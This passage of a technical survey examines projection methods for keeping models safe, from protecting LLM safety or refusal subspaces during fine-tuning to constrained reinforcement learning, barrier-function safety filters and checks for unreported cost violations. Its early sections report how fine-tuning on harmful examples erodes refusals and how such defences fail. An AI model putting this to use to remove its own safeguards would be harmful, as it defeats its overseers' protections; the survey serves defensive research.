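In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested such subspaces on five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's weights and used singular value decomposition to rank the directions of the difference by size. They took the largest directions as the candidate safety subspace and used random subspaces of the same size as controls.

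In one experiment, they fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples. The table compares models that kept only the part of the update inside a subspace of half the full rank. Each cell gives accuracy on maths problems, followed by the harmfulness score from 1 to 5:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Full update | Alignment subspace | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
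| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47%, 1.55 | 60%, 2.16 | 55%, 1.80 | 52%, 1.68 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61%, 1.47 | 73%, 1.99 | 65%, 1.69 | 64%, 1.57 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74%, 1.30 | 81%, 1.96 | 75%, 1.60 | 75%, 1.48 |

On all three models, projecting onto the alignment subspace kept more of the rise in harmfulness than projecting onto a random subspace, and on two it also kept more of the maths gain. If the alignment subspace held mainly safe changes, this projection would have kept the maths gain and removed the harm. Projecting away from the subspace lowered accuracy and harmfulness together, so it did not separate them either. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strongly affect behaviour in general, whether useful or harmful.

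Small differences in these scores call for caution. Keeping 99% of the rank in *random* directions reduced the 7B model's harmfulness from 1.96 to 1.63, though this should hardly change the update. One possible cause is rounding. The formula rounds the subspace's size down to zero for any parameter that is a single vector, so the projection may have discarded those updates.

Ponkshe and colleagues then asked whether any other subspace could be specific to safety. They measured the overlap between the main directions of two updates as

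$$\frac{\|Q_1^\top Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)},$$

where the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the $k_1$ and $k_2$ main directions of each update. The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment update and the harmful update should overlap most, since both change safety. In the aligned models, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most.

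Ponkshe and colleagues found the same pattern in activations. The activations for two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for maths prompts. They conclude that safety is not linearly separable, but overlap does not measure separability. Suppose harmless prompts produce the activations $(1,0.1)$ and $(-1,0.1)$, while harmful ones produce $(1,-0.1)$ and $(-1,-0.1)$. Both sets have the horizontal axis as their main direction, so their overlap is 1, yet the sign of the second number separates them perfectly. The accuracy of the polytope classifiers is therefore compatible with the measured overlap.

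### How curvature can defeat a projection

Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can damage safety even if its first step avoids every sensitive direction. They measure alignment loss as the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' replies to a set of alignment prompts, and assume the original model's replies are exactly right. For a small change $\Delta$ in the weights, the loss is about $\frac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix for these prompts. Let $P$ project onto the sensitive directions, the few in which $F$ is large.

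They treat fine-tuning as a continuous flow $\dot\theta=-g(\theta)$, where $g$ is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. Differentiating once more gives $\ddot\theta=-\nabla g\,\dot\theta=\nabla g\,g$, so after a short time $t$

$$\theta(t)-\theta(0)=-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\nabla g\,g+O(t^3),$$

with $g$ and $\nabla g$ taken at the start. If the first gradient has no sensitive component, $Pg=0$ and the first term causes no harm. But the second term can point into the sensitive subspace. Springer and colleagues assume that it does, with $\|F^{1/2}P\,\nabla g\,g\|\ge\gamma$ for some $\gamma>0$. The weighted movement in the sensitive subspace is then about $\gamma t^2/2$, and half its square gives

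$$\text{alignment loss}\gtrsim\frac{\gamma^2t^4}{8}.$$

For example, let the weights be $(x,y)$, the fine-tuning loss $-x-xy$ and the alignment loss $\frac12y^2$. At the origin, the fine-tuning step is along $x$, which does not change the alignment loss. But as $x$ grows, the gradient also pushes $y$ up, and $y$ reaches about $t^2/2$ after time $t$. The alignment loss is about 0.0000125 at $t=0.1$ and 0.0002 at $t=0.2$, so doubling the time multiplies the loss by 16.

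The published proof has a gap. It bounds the loss only up to an error of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. The fourth power can be rescued if the first gradient has no effect at all on the alignment loss to second order, that is, if $g^\top Fg=0$. The loss is never negative, and the flow can also run backwards in time, so a curve with no $t^2$ term cannot have a $t^3$ term either. Movement outside the sensitive subspace also contributes at order $t^4$, so the coefficient need not be $\gamma^2/8$. If $g^\top Fg$ is merely small, the loss grows with $t^2$ at first. (Their final formula also contains an extra factor for the size of $F$, which $\gamma$ already includes.)

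The derivation describes fine-tuning without a projection, or with one that corrects only the first step. If a method removes the $y$ component from every update in the example, $y$ and the loss stay at zero. A fixed projection can still fail if the sensitive directions change. Let the alignment loss be $\frac12(y-x^2/2)^2$, whose safe points form a curve. At the origin, the sensitive direction is again $y$. A projection that allows movement only along $x$ follows the tangent and leaves the curve. After a distance $t$, the loss is $t^4/8$, again a fourth power of the distance. This is the linearisation error described in the section on surrogates.

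Re-estimating the sensitive direction along the way reduces the loss. With a new estimate at the start of each of $n$ equal intervals in $x$, the final loss is $t^4/(8n^2)$, so using ten intervals instead of one makes it a hundred times smaller.

In their experiments, Springer and colleagues do not test the fourth power or measure $\gamma$, which they call computationally prohibitive. They report that $F$ has only a few large eigenvalues, but they estimated it from 100 safe replies. If each reply supplies one gradient, the estimate can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some of this structure comes from the sample size. They also scored finished updates by their overlap with the sensitive directions. The score mostly separated harmful from benign datasets when they trained all the weights, but not when they used LoRA. Two of their results are exceptions to their claim that all fine-tuning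 increases harmfulness. After LoRA training on either of two benign datasets, Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.10, compared with 1.11 before.

### Projecting safety updates away from capabilities

Projection can also preserve a model's abilities during safety training. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute gradients on small sets of ordinary tasks, build a subspace from them, and remove each safety gradient's component in that subspace. To first order, the resulting step leaves performance on these tasks unchanged and reduces the safety loss faster than a step in any other direction with this property.

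Their subspace has only two dimensions, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, they varied how often the method estimated it again. The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests, and SimpleQA tests short factual answers. Higher is better for both:

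| Training | StrongReject | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.83 | 3.33 |
| DPO without projection | 63.60 | 1.57 |
| Projection, never refreshed | 65.07 | 1.50 |
| Projection, refreshed every 10 steps | 65.04 | 2.91 |
| Projection, refreshed every 5 steps | 72.64 | 3.35 |
| Projection, refreshed every 2 steps | 80.59 | 3.49 |

A subspace that is never refreshed gives almost no benefit on these two tests. The curved example predicts this, but the experiment does not measure curvature, and noise in a single early estimate could have a similar effect.

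The gain in safety is harder to explain. Removing part of a gradient can only slow the immediate fall in the safety loss, so to first order the StrongReject score should be no higher than with plain DPO. The result also depends on the model, since on Llama3.1-8B the projection lowered the StrongReject score after DPO from 97.66 to 85.89.

Sun and colleagues report that adding the projection to a two-stage training process raised the average gain on Llama3.1-8B from 19.74% to 32.98%. However, this figure averages relative changes over ten tests, and SimpleQA alone accounts for more than the whole difference. Its score was 0.28 without the projection and 3.28 with it, against a starting value of 1.90. Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual tests. Among the tests with larger scores, the clearest benefit is in following instructions, where the projection raised the score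 from 43.25 to 57.67, still below the original 67.28.

### Protecting the refusal subspace

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protect safety more directly. They freeze the model's weights and train small edits to its activations instead. Before training, they extract a refusal cone from the aligned model and take the subspace it spans. The training loss then includes a penalty on the part of each edit inside this subspace:

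$$\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\|P_{\text{ref}}(\tilde h-h)\|^2.$$

Here $h$ and $\tilde h$ are the activations before and after the edit, and $P_{\text{ref}}$ projects onto the refusal subspace. As $\lambda$ grows, the result approaches that of strictly projecting the edits away from this subspace. With a finite $\lambda$, training can still leave some interference if it improves task performance enough.

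In the main test of RefusalGuard, models were fine-tuned on ten harmful examples. After ordinary LoRA training, 70.5% of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, compared with 0.85% with RefusalGuard. The RefusalGuard model was less accurate on school maths problems, scoring 67.0% against the LoRA model's 76.0%.

The success rates may overstate the improvement. In every row of the results, the attack success rate and the refusal rate add up to 100%, so an attack seems to count as successful whenever the model does not refuse. Another column appears to give the share of replies that scored 5 out of 5 for harmfulness. By this measure, RefusalGuard reduced harmful replies on AdvBench from 67% to 21%. This is still a large improvement, but the 21% is hard to reconcile with a success rate below 1%, unless the judge's scores also reflected the harmfulness of the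 request.

### Whether these results conflict

The results of Sun and colleagues depend on the overlap that Ponkshe and colleagues found. If safety training did not use the same directions as other abilities, removing those directions from the safety gradient would change nothing. In a model with 7 billion weights, a random gradient would have less than a billionth of its squared length in a two-dimensional subspace. The projection can therefore matter only if far more of the safety gradient lies in that subspace than would by chance.

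RefusalGuard more directly challenges the conclusion of Ponkshe and colleagues that projection is unlikely to reduce harm without a comparable loss of usefulness, but the two studies chose their subspaces differently. Ponkshe and colleagues used the directions in which alignment had changed the weights most, while Asif and Amiri used activation directions that control refusal. Directions chosen by the size of the change may not be specific to safety, and may leave out small changes that are decisive for it. The negative result is therefore strong evidence against subspaces like the one in Safe LoRA, but weaker evidence against subspaces chosen for their effect on behaviour.

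The tests also differ. Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether a projection could separate useful from harmful learning when one update contained both. RefusalGuard's main test contained only harmful examples, so a method that learned very little from them would also have passed. Running RefusalGuard on the mixture of maths and harmful data, with a random subspace of the same size as a control, would allow a direct comparison of the two claims.

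The curvature argument does not settle this dispute, because RefusalGuard leaves the weights frozen. It applies more directly to methods that keep changing the weights while protecting a subspace estimated at the start. The refresh experiment is an easy way to check these methods, since it only compares training with a fixed subspace to training with one that is re-estimated regularly. If the results differ widely, the original subspace no longer describes what the method is supposed to protect.

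## When no safe point can be found

A projection step fails if no point meets all its conditions. This can happen because the requirements contradict each other, because only the surrogate set is empty, or because safe policies exist but lie too far away for one step. Each case needs a different remedy, but the solver gives the same error message for all three.

### Three causes of one error message

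Suppose the two-choice robot must also be useful, so its designer sets a lower limit on $p+q$. The cost limit is still $pq\le0.16$.

If the designer demands $p+q\ge1.3$, the requirements contradict each other. Since $(1-p)(1-q)$ is never negative, $pq\ge p+q-1$, so every policy that meets this demand has $pq\ge0.3$. No algorithm can find a policy that meets all the requirements, so someone has to change one.

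If a policy must satisfy $p+q\ge1.1$ and stay within the cost limit, $(1,0.1)$ meets both requirements at a cost of 0.1. But linearising the cost at $(0.4,0.4)$ gives the condition $p+q\le0.8$, which contradicts the first requirement, so the solver reports failure even though the original problem is feasible. Linearising at $(0.8,0.2)$ instead gives $0.2p+0.8q\le0.32$, which $(1,0.1)$ satisfies.

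A limit on the step length can also cause the failure. At $(0.9,0.3)$ the cost is 0.27, and a single step of at most 0.1 cannot lower it below about 0.178. But two such steps towards $(1,0.1)$ reach a policy that meets both requirements.

If the problem becomes solvable with a larger trust region, the failure was local. If it becomes solvable after linearising at a different policy, the surrogate probably caused the failure, though the solution must still pass a check of its true cost. If neither change makes the problem solvable, the requirements may conflict, but proving that takes a different argument.

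### Proving that requirements conflict

If two closed convex sets have no common point and at least one of them is bounded, a hyperplane separates them strictly. This means there are a vector $w$ and numbers $c<c'$ such that $w^\top x\le c$ for every $x$ in one set and $w^\top x\ge c'$ for every $x$ in the other. No point can satisfy both inequalities, so $w$, $c$ and $c'$ give a proof of infeasibility that anyone can check without repeating the search.

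By Farkas' lemma, linear conditions $Cu\le b$ have no solution exactly when there are non-negative weights $q$ with $q^\top C=0$ and $q^\top b<0$. Such weights prove that no $u$ satisfies all the conditions, because the weighted sum of the conditions is $0\le q^\top b$, which is false. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance*, use this test to find contradictory safety conditions for groups of drones.

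In the two-choice example, adding $p+q\le0.8$ and $-(p+q)\le-1.1$ gives $0\le-0.3$, which proves that no point satisfies both inequalities. But the first inequality comes from the tangent plane, so the proof does not apply to the constraint $pq\le0.16$, which $(1,0.1)$ satisfies along with the second inequality.

To prove something about the true requirements, we need a convex set that *contains* the safe set. The set $p+q\le1.16$ works here, because it includes every policy with $pq\le0.16$. The line $p+q=1.2$ therefore separates these policies from those with $p+q\ge1.3$. Inner approximations are the right choice for guaranteeing safety, but they are useless for this purpose. In a small problem with known transition probabilities, we can write limits on expected totals as linear conditions on the occupancy measure, and a linear-programming solver will return either a policy that meets them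 or a Farkas proof that none does. For a deep network, nobody knows how to compute a tight enough outer set in general.

Without such a set, a failed search does not prove that no safe policy exists. For example, the policies with $pq\le0.16$ and $p+q\ge1.1$ fill 0.43% of the unit square, in two opposite corners, so a search that tries 100 random policies misses both corners 65% of the time.

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where a designer wants one policy that is safe for a range of starting states, dynamics and obstacles, but doesn't know whether such a policy exists. The method searches for a subset of these conditions that a safe policy can handle, while training the policy on that subset. The conditions it leaves out may still be solvable.

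### Projecting onto sets that do not meet

*Algorithms and Convergence Results of Projection Methods for Inconsistent Feasibility Problems* (Censor and Zaknoon, 2018) credits Cheney and Goldstein (1959) with showing that alternating projections between two convex sets converge to a closest pair of points, if such a pair exists. For example, if the conditions are $p+q\le0.8$ and $p+q\ge1.1$, projections starting at $(0.4,0.4)$ alternate between that point and $(0.55,0.55)$ forever. The distance between the two points, 0.21, measures how badly the conditions conflict.

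A closest pair always exists if one of the sets is bounded. Otherwise the gap can shrink to zero even though the sets never meet. This happens with the region above the curve $y=1/x$, for positive $x$, and the region $y\le0$, where the projections move to the right without end. In a network, a cap on the size of the weights rules this out.

For nonconvex sets, the gap depends on the starting point. With the true cost limit and $p+q\ge1.3$, a run from $(0.65,0.65)$ settles at a gap of 0.35, and one from $(1,0.3)$ at 0.14. A stable gap may appear even when the sets have a common point, as in the false cycles described earlier.

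Gubin, Polyak and Raik proved in 1967 that projecting in turn onto three or more convex sets, one of them bounded, leads to a repeating cycle with one point in each set. With only two sets, the cycle minimises the distance between its points, which measures how much the sets conflict. Baillon, Combettes and Cominetti (2011) proved in *There is no variational characterization of the cycles* that, in two or more dimensions, no single function has the cycles as its minimisers for every family of three or more convex sets.

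To prove this, they take three sets and suppose that some function $\Phi(y_1,y_2,y_3)$ is smallest exactly at the cycles, where $y_1$ is the projection of $y_2$, $y_2$ is the projection of $y_3$, and $y_3$ is the projection of $y_1$.

1. Let the first set contain only the origin and the second only a point $z$. Then $y_3$ is the point of the third set nearest to the origin, whatever that set is. So $\Phi(0,z,\cdot)$ can depend only on the distance from the origin, except at a few distances that the proof avoids. It therefore has the same value at $\rho z$ and $-\rho z$ for a suitable $\rho>1$.
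2. Now let the second set be the segment from $-z$ to $z$ and the third only the point $\rho z$. The cycle has $y_2=z$, so $\Phi(0,z,\rho z)<\Phi(0,-z,\rho z)$.
3. With $-\rho z$ as the third set, the cycle has $y_2=-z$, so $\Phi(0,-z,-\rho z)<\Phi(0,z,-\rho z)$. By step 1 the sign of the last entry makes no difference, so this contradicts step 2.

The point where a cycle of projections happens to stop is not a compromise between the requirements. For example, if a number must be at most 0, at least 1 and at most 0.2, projecting onto each set in turn repeats the values 0, 1 and 0.2. Averaged projections instead minimise the sum of squared distances to the sets and settle at 0.4, which still violates all three requirements.

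Combettes and Bondon's 1999 method, which Censor and Zaknoon also describe, usually suits safety better. It divides convex requirements into hard ones, which the solution must meet, and soft ones, whose total violation it minimises. If the robot's cost limit is hard and $p+q\ge1.3$ is soft, the best policies are $(1,0.16)$ and its mirror image, which are safe and reach a usefulness of 1.16. Averaging can instead settle near $(0.99,0.23)$, which exceeds the cost limit and still falls short of the 1.3 target.

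Dykstra's method fails more visibly, because its stored corrections grow without bound. Let $g$ be the gap between two convex sets $A$ and $B$, and $w$ the unit vector pointing across it from $A$ to $B$. Then $w^\top(y-x)\ge g$ for every $y$ in $B$ and $x$ in $A$. Each round adds such a difference $y-x$ to the correction for $A$, so the correction grows by at least $g$ per round in the direction $w$. By contrast, the correction shrank every round in the stalled run described earlier. *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* interprets the corrections as variables of a dual problem whose objective the method keeps raising. When there is a gap between the sets, that objective has no upper bound, so the method raises it indefinitely.

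### Recovery during training

When constrained policy optimization finds no safe policy in its trust region, Achiam and colleagues ignore the reward for that update and only lower the cost:

$$\Delta\theta=-s\,v,\qquad v=H^{-1}a,\qquad s=\sqrt{2\delta/(a^\top v)},$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights and $a$ is again the gradient of the predicted cost. This step goes to the edge of the trust region in the direction that lowers the predicted cost fastest, and a line search then shortens it if necessary.

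The formula covers only one limit, which is all their experiments had. If there is a second requirement, the recovery step may violate it. For example, a step of length 0.1 down the cost gradient from $(0.9,0.3)$ leads to about $(0.87,0.21)$. The cost falls from 0.27 to 0.18, but $p+q$ falls to 1.07, below the required 1.1.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the rule to a limit on value at risk, the cost that a run exceeds only with a small chosen probability. It replaces this limit with a stricter condition on the mean and variance of the cost. If no policy in the trust region has an acceptable mean cost, the update only lowers the mean. If some policy does but none meets the stricter condition, the update reduces the violation of that condition. Otherwise it improves the reward as usual. None of the three updates guarantees that the new policy meets the value-at-risk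 limit.

The projection method of Yang and colleagues needs no recovery rule for a single linearised limit, because a half-space always has a nearest point. But that point may lie far outside the trust region. If the current cost exceeds the limit by $b$, getting back takes a KL divergence of about $b^2/(2a^\top H^{-1}a)$, and this amount is added to $\delta$ in the worst-case bound:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta+b^2/(a^\top H^{-1}a)}\;\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

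With $\delta=0.0001$ and a return distance of 0.01, the bound permits ten times as much excess as it does for a safe start, where it was already too loose to be useful.

When no point meets both requirements, the only way to keep both is to relax the cost limit. For $p+q\ge1.3$, the lowest workable limit is 0.3, and only $(1,0.3)$ and $(0.3,1)$ meet it. A practical limit would have to be higher to leave room for estimation errors.

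A known safe policy can prevent the set of permitted policies from becoming empty. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks each candidate policy against several sampled models of the environment. It assumes that the designer can supply a policy whose cost stays below the limit by a fixed margin in every plausible model. With high probability, that policy passes the check in every episode, so there is always at least one permitted policy. The designer still has to find such a policy before training starts.

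### States that are safe now but cannot stay safe

A safety filter can run out of safe actions because of something the robot did seconds earlier, as with the car close behind a stopped lorry. Hao and colleagues call the states from which a given policy never causes a violation its *policy-dependent feasible set*. Suppose a car at 20 m/s is 60 metres from a wall. A policy that brakes at only 2 m/s² needs 100 metres to stop, so the car is outside this policy's feasible set. But the car can brake at up to 5 m/s² and stop in 40 metres, so a filter can still prevent a crash. Leaving one policy's feasible set is therefore a warning, but a crash becomes unavoidable only when the car leaves the feasible set for maximum braking, which contains the feasible sets of all policies in this task.

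Hao and colleagues train a network to predict a discounted risk, which they use to estimate a feasible set from data. In the simplest case, this risk is $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation, and zero if there is no violation. The feasible set contains the states where this risk is exactly zero. A trained network never outputs an exact zero, so they count a state as feasible if its predicted risk is below a small threshold. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a threshold of 0.01, a state from which the policy will crash after 460 steps would count as feasible.

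In their emergency-braking task, the learned boundary was close to the true one except in states rarely visited during training. The trained policy stopped in time from all 15 test states, at a cost 1.05% above the optimum on average. A policy trained with constrained policy optimization also stopped in time, but its cost was 39% above the optimum.

From every state in the set a filter protects, some action within the actuators' limits must keep the system in that set. This property is called *persistent* or *recursive* feasibility. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, argues that many papers assume it without checking, so their safety theorems amount to saying that a system is safe if something keeps it safe. Kim calls a function a *candidate* barrier until someone has shown that a permitted action always exists.

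Suppose the barrier limits the car's speed to $\alpha$ times its distance $s$ from the wall. As the car approaches at speed $v$, the permitted speed falls at a rate of $\alpha v$, so the car must be able to brake that hard. With $\alpha=1$ per second and a speed of 5 m/s, it needs 5 m/s², which its brakes can provide. With $\alpha=3$, it needs 15 m/s², which they can't, so the filter has no solution. The barrier $s-v^2/(2\cdot5)$ avoids this problem because full braking keeps it constant. But Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu (2026) point out in *SC3BF* that such a braking barrier also excludes states from which the car could steer around the obstacle.

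### Measured failures with several barriers and limited actuators

Kim simulated a robot with a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s² among ten fixed obstacles, with 100 trials per setting. A higher gain lets the robot approach obstacles faster. Each cell gives the share of trials with a collision, followed by the share in which the filter had no solution:

| Gain | Top speed 1 m/s | Top speed 3 m/s | Top speed 5 m/s |
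|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| 3 | 0%, 0% | 33%, 4% | 30%, 5% |
| 4 | 17%, 0% | 68%, 4% | 60%, 8% |
| 5 | 50%, 1% | 82%, 2% | 74%, 7% |

Infeasibility is much rarer than collision, so a low infeasibility rate is poor evidence of safety. A simpler filter, which only predicted the robot's position a moment ahead, always found a solution, but the robot still collided in 87% to 93% of trials. When the robot controlled its velocity directly, it never collided and both filters always found a solution, because such a robot can always stop. Demonstrations on these robots therefore provide little evidence about robots with inertia.

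Several barriers can conflict even if each is valid alone. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) gives an exact feasibility test for one quadratic barrier, but passing it separately for several barriers does not establish that they are feasible together. In *Beyond Collision Cones* (2025), filters with a valid barrier succeeded in every trial with one moving obstacle, while a filter whose barrier was not valid for the robot had no solution in 1.7% of trials. With more obstacles, filters using valid barriers from earlier methods also failed often.

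Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu prove that their filter always has a solution for a single obstacle. With 20, 50 and 100 moving obstacles, the better of its two versions reached the goal in 92%, 67% and 27% of trials. The best earlier method reached it in 84%, 48% and 17%. The 73% of trials that failed with 100 obstacles include collisions and time-outs, so that figure is only an upper limit on the infeasibility rate.

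Zhong and colleagues distinguish conflicts among the barriers from conflicts between the barriers and the actuators' limits. Stronger motors can resolve only the second kind. A group of $n$ drones has $3n$ control inputs and must satisfy $n(n-1)/2$ conditions, one for each pair to keep apart. For seven drones both numbers are 21, but for 20 drones there are 190 conditions and only 60 inputs. Having more conditions than inputs makes a contradiction more likely but not certain.

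Dense surroundings do not always make the filter infeasible. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) reports no infeasible steps in simulations with one and with three obstacles. But these are only two scenarios, and with three obstacles the spare clearance fell to a millimetre.

### When the filter has no safe action

When a filter has no solution, it returns no command, but the robot keeps moving. *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (2025) found that a wheeled robot using its barrier filters collided with moving obstacles only in the rare cases when the filter had no solution. The robot's behavior in those cases therefore matters a great deal.

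The usual answer is a *slack variable* $\xi$, which lets the filter violate the barrier condition at a price. *V-OCBF* (2025) minimises

$$\|u-u_{\text{ref}}\|^2+\lambda\xi^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot B(x,u)+\kappa(B(x))+\xi\ge0,$$

where $u_{\text{ref}}$ is the proposed action, $B$ is the barrier and $\kappa$ sets how fast its margin may shrink. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) also relaxes the barrier but keeps the input limits hard, since no penalty can make a motor exceed its maximum torque.

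*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) points out that slack turns a strict requirement into a penalty that someone has to tune and monitor. With a squared penalty, the filter also uses some slack when it doesn't need to. For example, if the policy proposes $u=0$, safety requires $u\ge1$, and $\lambda=100$, the filter outputs $u=0.99$ even though $u=1$ is available. A penalty of $\lambda|\xi|$ with $\lambda\ge2$ would give exactly $u=1$ here. Another option is to solve the strict problem first and allow slack only if that fails. In the V-OCBF experiments the slack stayed close to zero, which the V-OCBF paper attributes to training the barrier with the actuators' limits in mind.

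A backup controller, like the fallback policy described earlier, avoids slack by keeping one safe manoeuvre, such as full braking, available at every step. This shrinks the set of permitted states, because it excludes states where the backup fails but another manoeuvre might work. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) uses a backup to guard against moving obstacles hidden from view. At the highest obstacle densities, it succeeded in 86% of trials with one robot model and 70% with another, the best results among filters with hard constraints.

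If harm is unavoidable, there is no nearest safe action, but some actions do less harm than others. The learned filter in *FAITH* minimises the squared change to the action plus $\lambda$ times the predicted violation. If every action is unsafe, a large $\lambda$ makes it choose nearly the least harmful one. If the filter solves its problem exactly, the predicted peak harm exceeds the minimum by at most $D^2/\lambda$, where $D$ is the largest distance between two actions. With $D=2$ and $\lambda=400$, this bound is 0.01. After a strong push, the simulated humanoid stopped balancing and fell away from the region it had to protect. The filter's choice can be poor if the learned prediction of harm is inaccurate, and *FAITH* describes that prediction as a practical estimate, not a formal certificate.

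## Detecting violations that the projection does not report

A projection method checks whether a policy meets its limit by using a computed number that measures the actual harm only indirectly. The designer writes a cost function to represent the harm and limits its average. The algorithm estimates this average from a finite number of runs, often in a simulator and often with the help of a second network. The projection then uses a simplified formula for how the estimate changes with the policy. An error at any of these steps can cause a violation that the method does not report, and different errors need different tests.

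### Comparing the estimated cost with the real one

The basic test is to freeze the projected policy, run it many more times, and compare its average cost with the value the projection used. A discrepancy caused by a surrogate, such as a tangent plane, shrinks quickly as the steps get shorter. If the discrepancy doesn't shrink this way, the cost estimate itself is probably wrong.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, tested constrained policy optimization and a Lagrangian method with PID control. At various points in training, they compared the critic's estimates of future cost with the current policy's discounted cost, averaged over 1,000 runs. The estimates were consistently too low. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used 100 runs per comparison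 and found severe underestimation in a Lagrangian method that reuses old data. The method's policies also broke their cost limits. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) still names this bias as a cause of violations in such methods.

Both studies trace the bias to minimising a noisy estimate. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently off by +2 or −2 with equal probability. The lower estimate is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9. Training then uses these low values as targets for earlier states. If the same error recurs at every step and $\gamma=0.99$, an underestimate of 1 can grow to 99. This explanation fits constrained policy optimization less well, because its critic evaluates the current policy and takes no minimum. Its underestimates might instead come from a critic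 that starts near zero and learns slowly.

Wu and colleagues address this by training several critics and using the mean of their estimates plus a multiple of the standard deviation. But all the critics learn from the same data, so they can share an error that the standard deviation doesn't reveal. Gao and colleagues add an extra cost to states that resemble earlier unsafe ones, and adjust its size using costs from actual runs. When they added a fixed constant instead, a constant of 5 led to more frequent violations than 3, so a larger safety margin in the critic is not automatically safer.

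Learning from stored data adds another source of error, because the data come from a different policy. Suppose the two-choice robot entered the room in 10% of the stored runs, and we want the cost of the policy $(1,0.5)$. If we correct only for the robot's choice inside the room, we get $0.1\times0.5=0.05$, well below the limit of 0.16. The true cost is 0.5, because the new policy reaches the room ten times as often. In *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Kim, Seo and colleagues found this error in a family of offline methods. When they added a cost limit to one of these methods, it failed completely until they also corrected for how often the new policy visits each state. *COptiDICE* (2022), an earlier offline method, constrains an estimated upper bound on the cost for a similar reason.

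A cost estimate can also cover too few future steps. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, multiply each action's probability by $e^{-\lambda\hat c}$, as a KL projection does, but $\hat c$ predicts only the cost of the next step. At the robot's doorway both actions have an immediate cost of zero, so no value of $\lambda$ makes entering less likely. They prove that, for a fixed history, the *predicted* cost never rises as $\lambda$ increases, and note that this does not guarantee that the policy stays within its budget. The adjustment did lower the average cost in all five of their test environments.

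### When the same runs choose and certify the policy

Suppose training produces 20 candidate policies that each fail in 20% of runs, and the limit is 16%. We test each candidate in 100 runs and keep the one with the fewest failures. Each candidate has a 19% chance of failing 16 times or fewer, so the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 99%. The winner will typically have failed 12 or 13 times, so it will appear to be well within the limit. If we tested it again in 1,000 fresh runs, its chance of passing would be about 0.1%.

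Training creates the same bias even when no one explicitly compares candidate policies. The updates favour policies with high reward and low *estimated* cost, and some of these have a low estimate only by luck. Retrying a projection until a candidate passes a noisy test has the same effect. Certifying a policy therefore requires runs that were not used to train it, tune its penalty weight or pick the best seed. If the policy fails, the next version needs another new set of runs.

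Fresh runs remove the bias but not the noise. If the cost of a run always lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper bound on the expected cost:

$$\text{measured average}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

For $n=1{,}000$ independent runs, the added margin is 0.039, so a measured average of up to 0.121 is enough to certify a limit of 0.16. The margin is proportional to the largest possible cost.

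### Policies with the same average cost

Three very different policies can each have an expected cost of 0.16:

| Cost of a run | Share of runs with any cost | Chance that 100 runs show no cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 every time | 100% | 0% |
| 1 for a failure, otherwise 0 | 16% | practically 0% |
| 160 for a disaster, otherwise 0 | 0.1% | 90% |

If a failure counts as 1 toward the limit, a policy exactly on the limit fails in about one run out of six. A better projection will not change this, because the limit permits that failure rate. A failure rate of 0.1% requires a limit of 0.001.

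The policy with rare disasters usually looks perfect in a short test. Its average over 100 runs has a standard error of about 0.5, three times the limit, and reducing this to 0.016 would take about 100,000 runs. A test report should therefore include the share of runs that exceed the limit, the size of the excess and the worst run. Kwon and colleagues examine separately how often and by how much each method exceeds its budget.

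Adding up violations over time can also hide harm. A robot that presses on an object with 1 newton for 10 seconds and one that strikes it with 100 newtons for a tenth of a second both total 10 newton-seconds. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies that follow instructions using camera images, scores the depth of the worst violation instead of adding violations up.

A policy can also score well after a dangerous training run. *CRAX* (2026) is a benchmark that also records violations during training. In its tests, a method called P3O had the highest average learning efficiency but the most cumulative violation on all tasks except one. On a simulated humanoid task, its average excess over the cost limit was larger than the limit itself. Violations of this size may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a real robot.

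### How many clean runs are enough

Let $f$ be the true failure rate. The chance of no failure in $n$ independent runs is $(1-f)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $f$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

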